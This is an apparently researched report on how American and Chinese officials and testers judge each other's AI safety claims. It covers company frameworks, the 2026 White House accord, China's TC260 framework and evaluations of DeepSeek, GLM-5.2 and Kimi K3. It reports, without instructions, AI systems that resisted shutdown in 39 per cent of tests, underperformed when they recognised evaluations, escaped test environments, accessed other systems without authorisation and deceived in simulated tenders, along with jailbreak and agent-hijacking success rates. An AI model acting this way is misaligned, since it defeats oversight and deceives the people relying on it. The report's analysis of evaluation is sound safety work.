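# How rival AI powers judge each other's safety claims

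## What the two sides claim and who judges it

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments want the economic and military strength these systems may bring, but they also worry about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into a power grid or escapes its operators' control. Officials and developers in each country therefore make safety claims, which are statements that they test, limit or control their systems in a particular way, or promises that they will. People on the other side have to decide how far to believe these claims, and their decision affects whether they slow their own work, share a warning or sign an agreement.

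The United States and China lead AI development, though other countries develop it too. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, describes them as the two major driving forces of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. According to The Indian Express, American and Chinese developers also make the vast majority of models that could power a cyber break-in by agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A false safety claim from either country could conceal a system able to do harm abroad, while one from a country far behind would do its neighbours little harm.

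### One claim, three questions

In an invented example, an AI company announces that it has tested whether its newest model would help with biological weapons. It says the model gave a beginner nothing useful, and it promises to repeat the test before every future release. An official in the rival country reads this and wants to know whether the result is true, whether the company intends to keep its promise, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

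A company can publish a false safety result without lying. Its test may have used questions that were too easy, or left on safety filters that a determined user could remove. The model's behaviour can also make the result false. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, cites industry reports of models that recognised a test environment and then underperformed to get a better verdict.

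The company's intentions matter because half of the announcement is about models that do not exist yet. The company may be sincere now and still drop the test in two years, if a competitor has caught up and a month of testing would put the company behind.

A foreign official cannot enter the company's laboratory to check its claim. The company may also have good reason to keep its test questions secret, since detailed questions about pathogens are themselves a hazard. So a claim can be true and sincere but of no use to the official, who cannot verify it. A claim that is easy to check today can also no longer apply once the next model is released.

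How hard each question bites depends on the kind of claim. Biological testing before future releases is a pledge, and with a pledge intention is nearly everything, because there is nothing yet to inspect. A published test result concerns a named model, and an outsider who can get hold of that model can repeat the test. Laws and standards have public texts, which leaves open how strictly anyone enforces them. An incident report is a developer's admission that its system did something it should not have done. It embarrasses the developer, and this gives it some of the force of what theorists call a costly signal, an act that an insincere party finds dearer than a sincere one. (Some of that force goes if the victim was about to publish anyway.)

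A withheld release is probably the hardest claim to interpret. A developer may hold a model back because it is dangerous, unfinished, or awaiting a permit. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the internet regulator completed its rules, according to The Standard. The delays are decent evidence that the regulator can make companies wait, but no evidence of how dangerous the companies thought their chatbots were.

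### What the American side claims

The most detailed American claims come from the AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities, the thresholds for them, and the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses one. They have also published reports on model testing for at least some major launches.

These frameworks are company policies, which companies can rewrite. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. When Anthropic removed the pledge, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A Chinese analyst asking whether American pledges survive competition could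 cite this as a clear case of one that did not. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic made the change openly, so nobody had to keep relying on an abandoned promise.

Federal review of AI models is voluntary for the companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give officials early versions of their models to assess before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June, President Trump signed an executive order letting the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agrees. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026).

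The government then kept the details of the vetting secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked the president to publish the framework that supports the order and objected to a confidential process. The signatories were thinking of the American public, but the secrecy also affects readers in Beijing. They can learn that the United States examines its frontier models, but not what the examination consists of.

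The newest claim is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what the developer intends) and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

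The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he saw "tremendous self-policing". The text does not rule out later legislation. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a clean audit at one company may not mean the same as a clean audit at another. Its six signatories are individuals, and one of them, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had resigned by mid-November.

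The accord also has a domestic audience. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that its stated purpose is to give confidence to each company, its customers and the public. That purpose does not mention foreign governments, and none of the accord's four layers lets them see an audit. The outside auditor's findings could matter abroad if companies published them. As signed, the accord is a pledge, and a rival has little basis for judging it beyond the signatories' reputations.

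Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had each already disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A suspicious reader can take these reports as proof that American controls fail, but they also show that American companies sometimes disclose such failures.

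### What the Chinese side claims

China's safety claims start with its laws. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies added a policy on AI agents, which lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

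The AI Safety Governance Framework accompanies the binding rules. TC260 has issued a version every year since 2024. It released the third under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace and may develop beyond human foresight and control. It describes models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. It comes with a full English translation, which suggests that its drafters want foreigners to read it.

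Foreign readers will find support in it for more than one view of Chinese priorities. A single sentence in the opening principles gives development and safety equal weight, names promoting innovation as the first task, and makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave development and safety equal weight when he spoke the day after the release. In PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

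The framework also does not bind anyone directly. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the framework is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. That puts it somewhere between a pledge and a law, and an outsider would have to watch how regulators use it to know which it resembles more.

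The American research firm SemiAnalysis makes a sharper criticism, reported by The Indian Express, that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. It says the rules do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's raw capability, and that the new framework does not change this. If this is right, the Chinese claim that testing is mandatory can be true even though the tests miss what most worries American officials. A model can pass an assessment of what it tells the public without being tested on pathogens.

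Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.AI, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of an international summit in Seoul. Companies from both countries made identically worded promises, including to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments from a national industry alliance.

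SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for public, specific safety results for a named model. It did not count general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe. It found specific results for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

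These numbers are hard to interpret because nearly a hundred releases per company presumably include many minor variants that no one would expect to have their own report, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The companies may also have tested privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, or given results to the regulator. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control, which is harder to explain away. So there is often no Chinese claim like the invented laboratory's to believe or disbelieve.

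### Open-weight and closed models

An outsider can sometimes judge a model without relying on the developer's statement. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and everyone else can only send it questions and get answers. Leading American laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed, while Chinese developers have increasingly published their weights.

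Safety claims about open-weight Chinese models are easier to check than claims about closed American ones. An American government laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for as long as it likes, without the developer's permission or knowledge. A Chinese institute testing a closed American model has only the access that the company sells or grants, and the company can monitor its queries.

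TC260 criticizes both closed and open-weight models in its framework. It says that in a closed model, the developer alone decides how the safety mechanisms work, the rules are opaque, and outsiders struggle to audit them. In an open-weight model, users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Publishing the weights therefore makes a safety claim easier to check, but the claim may not hold for modified copies. A developer may truthfully say that its model refuses to help with weapons, yet within days someone else can have a version that does not refuse.

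Open weights are also limited as evidence. Outsiders can use them to test what one released model can do, but cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran, what data it used, or what stronger models it has not released.

### The assessors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models for the American government. It leads the pre-release evaluations that companies have agreed to, and it also evaluates foreign models, including Chinese ones. Until June 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, treats this as one of several name changes that marked a shift from shared risk to competitive advantage. The name is weak evidence of how CAISI tests models, but CAISI will have trouble persuading Chinese readers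 that it is neutral because its department also promotes American industry.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models from both powers. In August 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments. Britain is a third party with no national champion comparable to OpenAI or DeepSeek, but it is also a close American ally, and Chinese officials may give the alliance more weight.

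China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. It did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its leading figures, who include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and computer scientist Andrew Yao, credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. This describes the network as of June 2025, and it may have taken on more since.

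CnAISDA's members have influence in China because of their link to the state, but that link makes them less credible abroad. Two of the members are agencies with direct government ties, and China Focus describes how Western researchers cannot easily tell a Chinese colleague's own analysis from an official message. A Chinese researcher could have much the same doubt when reading CAISI's work.

Outside government, laboratories examine one another's models, and research institutes and firms such as Concordia AI and SemiAnalysis compare what developers publish. A laboratory can benefit from finding fault with a competitor's model, so there is reason to ask for its methods before accepting its results.

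Intelligence services have the most reason to ask what a rival is hiding, but they publish the least, apart from occasional statements. In September 2026, for example, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. His ministry did not publish any evidence it had for this. The public record therefore shows much more about how the two governments talk about each other's claims than about how they privately judge them.

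### Rivalry and shared danger

How an assessor judges a claim may also depend on what kind of contest the assessor believes the two countries are in. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose the leader in AI gains 10 points and the other side loses 10. If an accident could also take 50 points from each side, the contest would be mixed-motive, because the two would still compete for the lead but both would want to avoid the accident.

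In a purely zero-sum contest, neither side should believe the other's safety claims, because each would rather hide anything the other would benefit from knowing. But if an accident could harm both, each side sometimes has a reason to tell the truth.

American strategy documents often describe AI as a contest with one winner. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews, states that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On the Chinese side, the rivalry appears in the safety framework itself. TC260 lists faulty chips, vulnerable software and unnamed countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies as risks to AI systems, and the last of these covers American trade policy.

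Both countries still stand to lose from some of the same risks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and out-of-control agents among the risks that concern both. It cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a case that would hurt both at once, in which one country's agents accidentally enter the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

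Officials can hold both views at once. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

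## Tests and audits of a rival's models

The best-documented case of one side testing the other's models is the American government's work on DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study China's frontier models and publish what it found. On 30 September 2025 CAISI released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

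CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service.

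Some of the tests used a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Other tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. In one of these tests, according to Ticong, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

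CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong reports rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1 on one set of questions, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

Chinese regulators want something close to the opposite result on political questions. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies have to run and submit a battery of tests, mostly on political and social content. A model can therefore lose marks in Washington for behaviour that helped it pass review in Beijing, and neither political score measures whether the model would help make a weapon.

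Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated the evaluation as a win for American industry, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one company's models, which is too little to support a warning about foreign AI in general. *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, drew attention to the report's phrase "adversary AI". Lutnick's use of the results gives Chinese readers a reason to suspect them, but it does not make the measurements wrong. Anyone can download R1-0528 and try to jailbreak it, though outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks.

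The gap between 94 and 8 per cent may partly reflect how CAISI set up the models. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they also run separate filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals without the filters.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a later Chinese model, describes this arrangement explicitly. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without any, because someone hosting the weights would run them that way. It did not query the Chinese developers' own services, and it warns that results there may differ, especially on safeguards. If CAISI did the same in 2025, as Ticong's account suggests, the 94 per cent is the right figure for a company that wants to run DeepSeek on its own servers but a poor guide to how DeepSeek's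 own chatbot behaves.

### Other tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a comparison from DeepSeek's own technical papers, in which the company's model had a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claims that a "risk control system" around the model solves the problem.

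Researchers at the China Media Project tested the claim on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. They still got accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives with a simple jailbreak that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max also gave them detailed recipes.

UK AISI has also tested DeepSeek's safeguards. In July 2026, AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that the British testers could get round DeepSeek's guardrails on cybersecurity just by asking again.

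A rival government, a third country and the developer itself therefore agree that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. DeepSeek's own figure is the most persuasive of the three, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its faults. The three disagree on the size of the gap with American models. The ratio is about twelve to one in CAISI's figures and at most three to one in DeepSeek's, but the two compared different sets of models, and CAISI may have compared unfiltered models with filtered ones.

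### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, this time testing only its ability and cost, not its safeguards. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. The size of the American lead, though not itself a safety claim, affects how cautious each government thinks it can be, because a country that believes it is well ahead loses less by taking a month to test.

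CAISI calculated this figure using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

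CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The gap varies a great deal by subject, as some of CAISI's scores show (percentage of each benchmark solved):

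| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. DeepSeek had chosen different benchmarks from CAISI, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out. A model can also do well on a public benchmark because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data. CAISI keeps PortBench private to prevent this, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of it.

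CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them by their results. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to advertise American products would have had little reason to publish that finding.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and says the agency "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts the chart with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. In its text, CAISI puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months and does not claim that the gap is widening.

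Two honest charts could differ in this way. Suppose Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, eight months later. If both improve by 10 points a month, the gap is 80 points. If both speed up to 20 points a month, the gap grows to 160 points, though the delay is still eight months. The two indexes also use different benchmarks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

CAISI's next evaluation did not show a widening gap. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.AI released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and closer to four months behind on cyber tasks. Two models from two developers are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

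Such measurements do not seem to have settled the matter in Washington. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people there still describe China as catching up, even though evaluations have consistently put its models behind. They suspect that benchmarks miss something or that China has an advantage it has not shown.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable than its first report on DeepSeek. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the best one of each kind. None ever worked on GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept devising new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models.

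Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

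CAISI notes that all these scores cover misuse through prompts alone, and so understate how easily someone who removes the refusals could misuse GLM-5.2.

UK AISI then worked with CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3, and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. They had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

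They also ran ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall score was 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2's was 24 per cent. In its own report that month, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent on the same test, so small differences between models may come from how testers ran it.

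Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were much better attackers, but the evaluators had switched off those models' filters, which stay on for the public. The American results are more relevant to what the most capable model could do, but Kimi K3's are more relevant to what a stranger can do with a model today, because its developer planned to publish the weights within days and cannot recall them afterwards.

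The joint report is a partial check on CAISI, since British evaluators would have had to endorse any unfair comparison. But UK AISI is less useful here as an independent second opinion, because the two institutes ran the tests together. In August, UK AISI separately found that Kimi K3 had got past the restrictions of a test environment, which resembles what American companies have reported about their own models.

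### Chinese tests of Chinese models

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves. The Straits Times reported the results in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* and called them an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group.

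In some tests, Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of these tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The model still did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. It used DeepSeek's public application programming interface (API), through which any paying customer's software can send the model requests. Fangcun therefore tested the service that customers use, while CAISI tests downloaded weights. Fangcun should be more credible abroad because it published the 39 per cent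 figure, which a group set on protecting DeepSeek's reputation would have left out.

CAISI has not published a shutdown test of the same model, so there is no American result to compare with Fangcun's. There is a better comparison on deception. For *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits.

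In one study, agents based on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot competed for customers in a simulated tender. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that at least one false claim appeared in 84 to 88 per cent of sessions. After agents had learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models did no better in the same test, and country of origin made no apparent difference. The comparison is fairer than most because models from both countries faced the same task.

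Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that these were the warning signs American laboratories were seeing, "in less capable systems". Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown. Researchers had designed many of the experiments to provoke failures, so the failure rates do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

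### Results that companies do not publish

SemiAnalysis's October 2026 audit instead looked at what nine Chinese developers had published. Only 31 of their 857 releases had a safety result for the specific model, and nine of those 31 had one by launch. The Indian Express lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models. It searched their launch notes, technical reports and model cards (documents that describe each model) for a numerical result or a substantive conclusion about safety. It did not count a main model's result for that model's other sizes and versions.

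This rule lowers the percentage. If a company tests its flagship thoroughly and publishes the results, but releases nine smaller versions without any, nine of its ten releases count as having no result, even though the company has reported on the one that people worry about most. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

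A model may have been tested even if no results were published. The results of the tests Sheehan describes go to regulators, not the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has also run tests. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. CAICT has anonymized most of its reported results, so readers cannot match them to named models. SemiAnalysis's rule would exclude such results even though the tests took place.

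CAISI noted that Z.AI had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. Yet the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted every public hijacking attack. Z.AI had probably done safety work, and perhaps testing, that it did not publish.

Secrecy about safety tests makes a company's claims harder to trust. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it evaluates its models' safety and runs simulated attacks on them. Without the details, an American official cannot judge how good those tests were and may reasonably give the statement little weight. But the official would not be justified in concluding that DeepSeek made it up.

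SemiAnalysis also did not count American releases. American developers put out small variants and research models too, so the same rule would probably give them a low percentage. The audit supports the conclusion that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for a particular model, but it cannot show that they do so less often than American developers. That may well be true of flagship models, given the leading American companies' launch reports, but establishing it would require a count of both countries' flagships.

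The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from several countries together, though it assesses their safety practices more broadly, including governance and research. Anthropic earned the highest grade. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to a company's safety practices, at least among the companies with the lowest grades.

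### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions also test American models, though less detail about these tests is public. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed the safety of about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of roughly 100 pages. Import AI, an American newsletter on AI research, reported that they studied similar risks to Western laboratories and reached similar findings.

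In August 2026, Concordia AI used its newsletter, AI Safety in China, to announce an update to its Frontier AI Risk Monitor in which the risk indices had risen severalfold. Such indices can rise because models have become more capable or because their safeguards have weakened, and the two causes would call for different responses.

The Shanghai study is useful because Chinese testers applied the same methods to models from both countries. They found broadly similar results for both, which would have disappointed anyone trying to show that American models were uniquely dangerous or that Chinese ones were safe. The study does not confirm any particular American safety claim, since agreement about which risks exist is much weaker than agreement about one model's score.

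Chinese testers also have worse access than American ones, because the leading American models are mostly closed. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and put them on its own servers. It used online services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but for its capability tests it had versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with the filters switched off, which the public cannot get.

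A Chinese institute that uses the public versions of a rival's models gets them with the filters on, and the company can close the institute's account. When the China Media Project tried its jailbreak prompts on OpenAI's models, OpenAI terminated its accounts after a single prompt. This is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works. It also means that an outsider without the company's permission may never collect enough answers to measure how effective the safeguards are.

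Even with enough answers, a tester may not know what they measure. A refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the company can change the filter at any time without telling anyone. Two testers who ask the same question a month apart may therefore be testing different systems. But if CAISI has downloaded the weights, it can keep one version and test it again years later.

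OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so Chinese institutes can test it just as CAISI tests GLM-5.2, though it is not OpenAI's most capable system. Some Chinese models are closed. AI Under Heaven notes that Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed before announcing in July 2026 that it would open Qwen-3.8. The same month, ChinaTalk cited a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would reduce American testers' advantage and make it harder for each side to check the other.

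### What tests cannot show

Even a tester with full access only learns how a model behaves during the test. Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was under evaluation, so it might act differently in normal use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 39 per cent figure for disabling the shutdown software is too low. The figure could be too high if the artificial situation provoked behaviour that ordinary work would not. Testing downloaded weights does not remove this problem, because the model can still recognise a test from the wording of the task.

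Researchers in both China and the United States are studying models that notice they are being evaluated. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a 2025 Chinese paper, *Evaluation Faking*, as a close counterpart to Anthropic's work on the problem. It also cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Testers on both sides therefore know about this weakness in their methods, and a government that quotes a reassuring score without mentioning it omits something its own experts could have told it.

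Testers can also evaluate only the models they know about and can access. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag compares publicly released models. A Chinese laboratory could have a better model that it shows only to government ministries, which is one of the futures ChinaTalk's writers imagine. Benchmarks of released models cannot rule out this kind of hidden advantage, which worries some people in Washington. Chinese institutes likewise cannot test models that American companies use internally before release.

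Intentions are even harder to infer from a score. GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often than American models do. Z.AI may have decided that the risk was small, lacked the staff to reduce it, or put the release date first. CAISI would get the same result in each case, but an American official would want to respond differently. Repeated tests help a little. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's newer model behaved better than its predecessors in several tests, which suggests that the company was working on the problem. DeepSeek may have done this because it takes the danger seriously, or because customers do not want an agent that shuts down other people's programs.

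## What officials, laboratories and analysts say of the other side

Test scores do not reveal a developer's intentions, yet officials, researchers and commentators in both countries often write about the other side's intentions. Their published statements are good evidence of how they want others to see a safety claim, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

People may reject a rival's safety claim because they think the rival does not mean it, lacks the skill to do what it says, or is making a claim that no outsider could ever check. A company accused of incompetence can respond by publishing better tests, but these will not satisfy someone who thinks safety is a pretext for holding China back.

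### Two readings of the Mythos release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too destabilising for cybersecurity to release to the public. It gave a small group access to a limited version for defensive security work, and later added about 150 organisations. The wider public had to wait until Anthropic added more guardrails.

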